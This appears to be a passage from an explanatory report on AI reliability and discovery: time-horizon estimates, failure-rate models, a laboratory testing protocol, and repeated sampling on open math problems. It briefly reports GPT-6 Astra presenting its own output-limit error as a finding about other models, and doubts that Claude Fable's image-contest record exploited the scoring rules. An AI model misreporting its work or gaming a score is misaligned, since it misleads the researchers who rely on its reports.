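Task length is one difference that researchers have measured carefully. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes most of the figures, including leading models' 50% time horizons, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* summarises the method, which begins by timing people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. Each model then attempts each task about eight times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

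*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models have a time horizon of about 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon measures how long the tasks would take a skilled person, not how long the model runs. It is weak evidence of how models perform on other kinds of work, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they did worse on tasks requiring judgement.

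A researcher will rarely accept work that is wrong half the time. The simplest way to estimate how long a task can be at higher success rates is to assume a constant failure rate, meaning that every minute of human work carries the same risk of ending the attempt. The chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

success = 0.5^(*t* / *T*₅₀)

where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. To find the horizon for another success rate *p*, multiply *T*₅₀ by ln *p* / ln 0.5. For 80% the multiplier is 0.322, which turns 27 hours into 8.7 hours. For 99% it is 0.0145, which leaves 23 minutes.

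Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this rule, which treats a long task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. He drew the rule's curve over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the six, METR's 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes. The 80% horizon was therefore about one-quarter of the 50% horizon, while the rule predicts about one-third.

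### Whether the failure rate is constant

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, to METR's data. It can be written as

success = 0.5^((*t* / *T*₅₀)^*k*)

With *k* = 1, this is the constant-rate rule. A *k* below 1 means the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Every model's *k* was below 1, and most were around 0.6. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts this as evidence against a constant rate. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, using a *k* below 1 instead of 1 makes a large difference to the predictions for short tasks.

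| For a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% | Constant rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Longest task at 90% success | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Success on a one-hour task | 97% | 91% |
| Success on a 54-hour task | 25% | 35% |

Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth for today's models. METR's curve fits the older data slightly better than the Weibull does, yet Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. The curves agree in the middle but diverge at the ends, where there are few results. The 80% figures are therefore rough estimates, and the 99% figures are little more than guesses. The ratio of about 0.2 that Mineault and colleagues found for models from GPT-4 to Mythos would put the 80% horizon at 5.4 hours, between the values in the two columns.

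Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a falling rate in curves like these can't show that an agent becomes safer once it has survived the early part of a job. An agent might have a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks, which suit it well, and one hour on the other half, which suit it badly. Its failure rate would never change within any task, but its average success would be 75% on one-hour tasks, 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on twenty-hour tasks. The curve would flatten as it does for a mixed group of strong and weak performers.

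Repeated runs can distinguish between the two explanations. If a model fails at a constant rate over time, it is exactly as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task with the same hourly failure rate. Success on the long task is more likely than two short successes if the risk of failure falls during a task, and less likely if the risk rises. Zhao made this comparison using METR's public data, which include many repeated runs.

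None of Zhao's main analyses found that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, the results were evidence against a constant or falling rate. In the second release, that evidence disappeared when Zhao included only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. The comparison also relies on assumptions the data can't verify, such as that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. It is therefore unclear how the failure rate changes during a task, but there is no good evidence for relaxing supervision partway through a job because it has gone well so far.

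Failures also cluster by task. Zhao cites a re-analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites a calculation of the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. This length is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, the length at which a single run succeeds half the time. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the failure rate were constant. A few runs of the same task are therefore quite informative about whether the agent can do that task at all.

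The horizons are also uncertain, because there are few very long tasks and METR often has to estimate how long a person would need for them. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the human times could reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no reduction to 60%.

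*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found a bias in the other direction. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

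Difficulty rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A laboratory can use a published horizon to decide which tasks are worth testing, but not to predict how often a model will succeed on the laboratory's own tasks.

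### Consistency has improved less than accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested reliability more directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They used 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months from early 2024 to mid-2026. The models, running as agents, worked on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and file handling, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

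Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of the instructions, made some of its tools fail, and changed details such as the format of dates. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. The score for consistent outcomes is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* for each task is the share of its runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do.

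Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and the effect varied greatly between models. Users can often anticipate a broken connection, but they seldom think of their own phrasing as a source of error.

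Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their success rate. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. On GAIA, however, discrimination, which means having higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help researchers decide which answers to check.

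Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to approach a problem. The scoring may also contribute, since an agent that fails a task all five times gets the same perfect consistency score as one that always succeeds. Consistency is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

The study covers two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show how consistent those models are. Over the two years it covers, accuracy rose but consistency improved little. A laboratory therefore shouldn't assume that a new model with a higher score will also be more consistent.

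Mistakes in writing a test can make a model look less accurate and more overconfident than it is, as happened with τ-bench. The benchmark originally had 50 tasks of this kind, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, the agents' accuracy rose and their confidence matched their results better. Some of the apparent overconfidence had come from correct answers being marked wrong.

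### Work that would pass an employer's review

Benchmark tasks usually come with everything a model needs and require one answer. Real work also involves finding the context and knowing what the result is for. To test models on this kind of work, Epoch AI gave them tasks that its own staff do, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the scores of six leading models in five categories of work.

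The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the marking scheme on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% still counts as failure, because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The items the models met may also have been the easy ones, so the score doesn't mean that they are 65% of the way to doing the job.

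One of the errors would be dangerous in a laboratory. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up might have believed it. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow but still produced a chart too crowded to read.

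Through the tests, Epoch also found work it could hand over. Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch removed that task from the evaluation and now partly automates it. Epoch learned this by judging the results of one narrow task as it would judge a colleague's work, and could not have learned it from the overall score of 65%.

### A protocol for a laboratory

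A laboratory can do the same on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends choosing tasks that people regularly do and repeating the test as models improve. The best source is a record of recent work, such as the last three months of analysis requests, code changes and literature searches. Drawing about 30 tasks from it at random prevents a bias toward impressive problems or trick questions. The sample should include easy and tedious tasks, because models with uneven abilities fail at some of those too.

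Before testing the model, someone in the laboratory should write down what an acceptable result looks like for each task and how long a person took to produce one. A second person should check the answer key. It also helps to have a colleague who knows the work predict whether the model will succeed. Comparing these predictions with the results shows how well the laboratory already knows the model's limits.

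Each task then needs five wordings, each written by a different member of the group and run twice, which makes 10 attempts per task and 300 in total. Differences between two runs of the same wording are due to chance. If some wordings succeed consistently and others fail, the phrasing is responsible, and the group can find out which details the model needs. Testing only one wording would miss failures caused by rewording, which Rabanser and colleagues found to be common.

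A few successes are weak evidence that a model is reliable. An agent that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Showing with the usual 95% confidence that a model is right at least 99% of the time takes about 300 successes without a failure. These must come from different tasks of the same kind, because repeated runs of one task mainly show how the model handles that task. Most laboratories can't run a test this large unless a program can mark the results.

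After each attempt, the laboratory should ask the model how likely its result is to be correct. It should keep a separate log of errors made with high confidence, say above 90%, recording the task, the wording, the stated confidence, what was wrong and how somebody noticed. If these errors have something in common, such as figures read off images, the laboratory has found a kind of task on which the model is unreliable. Without such a pattern, the model's confidence is no reason to skip a check. Models also differ in how often they guess when they lack an answer, so a log made for one model doesn't carry over to another.

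Results are best kept separate for each kind of task. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of plotting tasks and 50% of protocol designs. The average is 72.5%, but a group that designs four protocols for every plot would see a success rate of 59%. The group would do better to use the model for plots and design its own protocols, or to use the model's protocols only as drafts.

How reliable a model needs to be depends on how its output will be used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable when it runs on its own. A laboratory might accept a 90% success rate for plots that a student checks, but not for a script that deletes raw data after processing.

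A group needs to test again whenever the model, scaffold or tools change. The tasks should stay off the internet between rounds, since a model that has seen the answers during training, or can look them up, will appear more reliable than it is. Marking takes most of the effort. A group that can't mark 300 results by hand can start with the tasks it most wants to hand over to the model, and mark those ten attempts properly.

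## Choosing problems an unreliable model can solve

A model that gets one attempt in a hundred right is no use for making a laboratory's weekly plots, but it may still settle an open question. A researcher can use repeated sampling, running the model many times on one problem and keeping any attempt that passes a verifier. Whether this works depends on the problem as much as on the model.

### Why most attempts can fail

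Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 500, the chance that all 500 fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, which leaves a 99.3% chance of at least one discovery.

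| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 500 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 99.3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 39.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 4.9% | 29,956 |

If a model has a small probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of solving it at least once. A new model that raises *p* from 0.01% to 1% still fails 99 times out of 100, so a reliability test would barely show the improvement. But it cuts the attempts needed from about 30,000 to 300. A new model can therefore solve an open problem soon after its release, even though it remains unreliable.

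### When more attempts stop helping

The formula uses the success rate on the problem at hand, which can't be inferred from an average over similar problems. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts across 100 problems. If the rate is 1% on every problem, 500 attempts at each will solve about 99 of them. If the model always solves one problem and never solves the others, the same number of attempts will solve only one. The second case is plausible because all the attempts come from the same trained network and may all lack the same idea.

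*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides some of the few public data on which problems an unreliable model can solve. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Bloom picked 68 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty. To solve one, a model had to write a proof or disproof that a program could check, within 72 hours and a budget of $300. Five models each tried every conjecture once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none.

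The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, it solved one conjecture in six of six attempts, another in four of four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three each. It solved none of 56 others in 172 attempts. In total, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7.3%. If every attempt had a 7.3% chance of success, the probability of 172 failures in a row would be about two in a million. The success rate therefore varies widely between conjectures, even though an expert put them on the same list.

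The first run cost roughly $20,000 and solved two conjectures, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much, and solved five. The extra attempts also varied in budget and set-up, so they don't show what repetition alone would achieve. A few failures don't prove that the model can't solve a conjecture, since a model with a 30% success rate fails three times in a row 34% of the time.

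Some blind spots come from the prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price worked on these problems with GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make each problem sound easier than it was. Five hundred attempts with their original prompt would all have had the same handicap.

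An expensive verifier can make discoveries more expensive even when the model succeeds more often. If an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *v*, and the success rate is *p*, the expected cost of a discovery is (*a* + *v*) / *p*. Suppose each attempt costs $5. With a 1% success rate and a proof checker that costs a cent to run, the expected cost is $501. With a 10% success rate and an expert who charges $2,000 to check each answer, it is $20,050, about 40 times as much. Adamczewski and Bloom give the real example of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' unpublished work, which used a pool of 30 expert referees to judge 39 submissions.

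At a 1% success rate, 500 attempts produce about five right answers and 495 wrong ones, and researchers can't tell them apart without a verifier. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake. A weak verifier still lets some wrong answers through. For example, a statistical test at the usual 5% level would pass about 25 of 500 worthless hypotheses.

### The unit distance problem

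The famous discoveries of 2026 are harder to assess than Bloom's 68 conjectures because companies seldom publish their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Two Google DeepMind projects did report totals. Quanta Magazine reports that one ran Gemini on 700 Erdős problems listed as open and found new solutions to four, while the other resolved 9 of 353. The figures don't include the number of attempts at each problem.

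The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is to find the maximum number of pairs among *n* points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős used a suitably scaled square grid and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, with the maximum growing like *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014.

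The grid has many pairs of points the same distance apart because some whole numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so the distance √65 occurs in several directions. Mathematicians describe the grid points as numbers *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a series of increasingly complicated number systems, in which far more pairs of points are one unit apart.

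OpenAI ran a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems rather than selecting this problem individually. The model produced the mathematical argument in a single run, and people then improved the write-up using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The number of runs and problems that came before that success is not public. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that companies have disclosed little about such experiments.

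In this case, a group of mathematicians verified the proof by reading it. Nine of them published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of the nine, Victor Wang, points out that the checking went smoothly because the simplified argument takes only a few pages, and that people may have less patience with longer ones. Checking the proof by machine was possible but cumbersome. According to Epoch AI, the original proof was 18 pages, and its later translation into Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof uses.

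Bloom says people had missed the construction because finding it would have required a good mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something that Erdős firmly believed, persist with unfamiliar number systems, and know a specialised branch of number theory. Sawin adds that the natural first step is misleading. Replacing the grid with any other fixed number system gives the same bound as Erdős, so anyone who tries this has no reason to go on to a whole series of number systems. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample and made no progress.

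Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had been asked to look for one and had spent a similar amount of time on it. That suggests the model did well partly because it searched where people saw little point in searching. Arul Shankar, who studied the model's recorded reasoning, found that it spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample.

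*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, that later arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's argument. The agents took 15 rounds, passing partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. These attempts weren't independent, so the simple formula doesn't apply. Sharing notes can raise the success rate of later attempts, but it can also spread an early mistake to all of them. The researchers also picked a problem they knew a model had already solved.

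### How surprising a proof can search reach?

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until one worked, while a proof seemed to need a major new idea. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down, someone without them can find them by trying at most 2ᵏ possibilities.

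His measure applies naturally to repeated sampling. If a model guessed all k bits at random, each attempt would succeed with probability 1/2ᵏ. For seven bits, that is 1 in 128, so a few hundred attempts would probably be enough. For 20 bits, it is about one in a million. A trained model guesses better than chance, so it needs fewer attempts, but the number still rises steeply with each surprising idea the proof requires.

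Gowers thinks the unit distance proof needed only short hints, such as looking for a counterexample and generalising the known construction. He suspects that the 2010s solution of a related problem, about how few different distances a set of points can have, needed many more hints. Nobody has measured how many either proof needed. In May, he also expected that AI would soon solve problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

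### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two nearby points end up in the same place. According to the conjecture, no two points at any distance would then end up in the same place, and another polynomial map would undo the first.

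In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that came from work by Claude Fable. With *u* = 1 + *xy*, the map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

(*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*)

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student can confirm this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They report that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. The number of attempts is not public.

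A solution that is easy to check can still be hard to find. Tao calculates in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of such a map could have about 1,300 unwanted terms, all of which must cancel. A general polynomial of this kind has only 120 adjustable coefficients, so he thinks brute force is highly unlikely to find the map. The model must have proposed candidates far better than random ones. Tao also gives a structural reason why the map works. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so it can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways. The map is built on that multiplication, which is why it sends three points to the same point.

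The conjecture remains open in two dimensions. A counterexample settles only the cases it covers.

### Searching for record curves

The search for unusual elliptic curves comes closest to pure trial and error. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its infinite families of fractional solutions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and mathematicians have searched for curves with higher ranks for decades. The record rose to at least 28 in 2006 and at least 29 in 2024.

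In August 2026, Alpöge and Ava Howell used Claude to find a curve of rank at least 30, then one of at least 31. Bischoff reports in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that they used an internal version of the model and a relatively simple prompt. But both knew the field well enough to choose a promising target and recognise a good result. By November, two groups had together found three curves of rank at least 32. A program checks such a claim by confirming that 32 points lie on the curve and are independent.

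Estimates of the number of candidates are rare, but Samuel Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist who helped find two of the three curves, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that he and others had searched about 10¹⁹ curves. That figure counts curves that computers sifted through, not separate attempts by a language model. With three successes in about 10¹⁹ curves, the search was practical only because computers can discard unpromising curves with very little computation.

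All the new records come from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular geometric surface. Li has since found other surfaces that also work. But finding more curves can raise the record without helping to settle whether ranks have an upper limit. That question remains open, and the people searching see no sign that anyone has a method for answering it.

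### The Riemann hypothesis

A long proof is a harder test of the idea that search and checking explain these discoveries. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a smooth estimate. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) puts the proof at 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers, which accepted every step.

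No model could produce a proof of that length by writing complete drafts until one is right. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 intermediate results and a model proves each of them in 10% of attempts. The chance of getting them all right in one draft is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If a checker tests each result separately and the model repeats only the failures, the whole proof takes about 10,000 attempts. With separate checks, the number of attempts grows in proportion to the length of the proof instead of exponentially.

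That explains how an error-prone model can write an enormous correct proof once somebody has a plan, but it doesn't explain where the plan comes from. A checker can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it leads towards the theorem. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder in his own work to discover the right intermediate statements than to prove them.

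Alpöge chose the problem, which had interested him since he was a student, and he seems to have directed much of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account. He started with an easier setting, then steered the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. There is no public count of the strategies that failed. Running the same model without his guidance and counting how often it reached the decisive idea would show how much the discovery depended on him.

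Mathematicians can't yet use the proof to test Gowers's idea about hints either, because nobody has a version short enough to learn from. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable proof passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but can't say how many surprising ideas the proof required.

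### Where discoveries have sped up

Individual successes don't show whether a whole field is making discoveries faster. In August 2026 METR looked for changes in the pace of public discoveries in three areas, with January 2026 as the likely turning point. It found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. Mathematics showed some acceleration, and optimisation showed no clear acceleration. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects some mistakes remain.

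The vulnerability figures are striking because the counts for 2026 cover only part of the year.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, up to | Marked as AI-related in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

Microsoft's total corresponds to about 2.5 times the 2025 rate, but only 1.3% of the entries show any sign of AI use. Either many of the people who found the vulnerabilities didn't mention using AI, or much of the rise has other causes. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has grown more slowly. In one database, it rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Attacks can come long after disclosure,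 so the gap may narrow.

The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but not every paper reports a discovery. METR also checked five well-known lists of open problems and found that AI had helped solve three of the problems in 2026. These were the Jacobian conjecture and two from the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 problems. People had solved just under two problems a year from Green's list since 2019.

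The seven optimisation series showed no comparable change:

- **Training small networks.** In a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not unusual for that contest. A similar contest for language models had five AI-credited contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.
- **Mathematical planning software.** Gurobi, a commercial solver, gained 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in its four releases from 2022 to 2025. A public library of planning problems also showed no rise in the rate of better solutions.
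- **Chess.** The program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013. One change credits a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster.
- **Compression.** The record in a contest to compress a fixed portion of Wikipedia has not moved since October 2023.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The best proven limit on how the number of steps grows with the size of the matrices has improved by only 0.0024 since 2010, and people found every improvement.

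METR gives four possible reasons for the differences between fields. People may have spent much more on running models to find vulnerabilities. Models may be better at some kinds of discovery because of their training or the nature of the problems. Companies may keep some discoveries secret, especially ways to make their own AI systems more efficient. Some fields may also keep better records, which makes an acceleration easier to see.

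In terms of repeated sampling, METR's first explanation is about the number of attempts, the second is about the success rate, and the other two are about whether outsiders hear of the successes. Ease of checking can't explain the pattern alone, since a program can score most of the optimisation series. The supply of undiscovered targets is a more likely factor, and it fits METR's second explanation. Old software contains many separate flaws, each of which counts as a discovery, whereas a speed record has a single current holder and gets harder to beat with every improvement. Measured scores can also mislead. METR mentions a later claim of 1.828 seconds by Claude Fable in the image contest that comes with doubts about whether the model exploited the scoring rules.

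Later results made several of METR's mathematical entries out of date within three months. METR had found that one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had been solved since 2000, and none by AI, and had judged the set too small to show a trend. OpenAI then announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University presented a stronger result on Navier–Stokes on the day of the Riemann announcement. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are also on a list by the mathematician Stephen Smale, where METR had counted only the Jacobian conjecture as solved with AI. The Riemann hypothesis is on David Hilbert's 1900 list too, where METR had found no AI solutions.

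The optimisation result also needs updating, though none of the seven series has to change. In October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. They need slightly fewer steps than the *n* log *n* of the standard method. In November OpenAI proved that about *n*√(log *n*) operations are enough, and that no method can do better in the usual mathematical model of the task. METR didn't track this problem. The result shows that AI can improve on a famous algorithm, but an advantage that appears as *n* grows very large may not make any existing program faster.

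### Criteria for choosing a problem

When choosing a problem, a research group should first consider how it will check the answer. Before the first attempt, it can write down which output would count as a success, who or what will test it, and how much time and money each test will take. Good targets include a counterexample, a program that gives the same results in less time, or an input that reliably crashes a piece of software, because each has a clear test. If two experts would disagree about whether an answer is right, repeated attempts will mostly produce more disagreement, and the work needs closer supervision from the start.

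The problem should also be one where a wrong attempt does no harm. A false proof wastes only the money spent on it, but a failed experiment may use up a rare tissue sample.

It helps to choose problems where a disproof counts as well as a proof. A search for an object that doesn't exist can go on forever, and the makers of an earlier Epoch AI benchmark estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required form. Adamczewski and Bloom reduce this risk by accepting either a proof or a disproof. Two of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions were disproofs, which a group that asked only for proofs would have missed.

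The choice also depends on why the problem is still open. Litt suggests that a well-known problem might have a short solution that everybody missed because the specialists share a mistaken belief about the answer, or because the solution uses ideas from a field they don't know. Such problems suit models, which have broad knowledge and can be used to try approaches that look unpromising. A model is less likely to succeed on a problem that experts think needs a new theory. The Riemann proof shows that it can, at least with an expert guiding the search.

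Researchers should search the literature before committing large resources to a problem. On Christmas Day 2025, Barreto announced that a model had solved Erdős Problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. When Google DeepMind reviewed 700 problems, its team found old solutions to nine, more than twice the number it solved for the first time. A forgotten solution can be useful, but finding one takes much less work than rediscovering it.

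A group with several suitable problems should usually try each a few times before concentrating on one, because success rates differ widely. In the Erdős benchmark, one attempt at each problem found two of the five solutions for less than a tenth of the total cost. The attempts should also differ. Some can look for a proof and others for a counterexample, with different prompts and, if possible, different models. Later attempts can build on notes from earlier ones, as in *Stellar Colosseum*, but a few should start without them in case the notes are wrong.

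The group also needs a spending limit, because it takes many failures to show that a problem is hopeless. After *n* failures in a row, the success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. It could be 14% after 20 failures, and it takes about 300 failures to lower that upper bound to 1%. Suppose an attempt costs $300 and a solution is worth $30,000 to the group. The search is worthwhile only if the success rate is above 1%, but ruling out a rate that high would cost about $90,000, three times what the solution is worth. The group therefore has to decide in advance how much it is willing to lose, and stop there unless an expert sees real progress in the failed attempts.

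A group that logs the prompt, cost and outcome of every attempt, including failures, can estimate *p* for the next problem of the same kind. Published discoveries almost never provide this estimate.

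## Handing over open-ended research

A log of attempts is useful only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded. In much research, deciding what counts as success is part of the work. For example, a group studying why some patients recover faster than others has to choose a hypothesis, design a study that could refute it, run the study, respond to criticism, and decide whether to publish, change course or give up.

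Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, distinguish open-ended research from tasks in which an agent tries to improve a fixed score. They list several projects in which agents beat human experts at these tasks, for example by making a small language model train faster. When they gave agents open-ended questions, the agents did nearly all the engineering themselves but made poor decisions about what evidence to collect and when to change course.

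### Ideas

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of models' research ideas. The researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A model extracted the puzzle behind each paper and the relevant background, and the researchers filtered out text that gave away the paper's hypotheses. They then asked 26 models to propose hypotheses.

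Each participating scientist received five of these hypotheses for their own paper. They rated how novel, feasible and probable each one was, and how favourably they viewed adopting it. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

The ideas got middling ratings in every field, and social scientists gave the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. The scientists rated only ideas from models, so the survey can't show whether they would have rated a colleague's ideas higher. Bao and colleagues chose the five most dissimilar hypotheses for each paper, so the ratings don't describe what a user would get by asking one model once.

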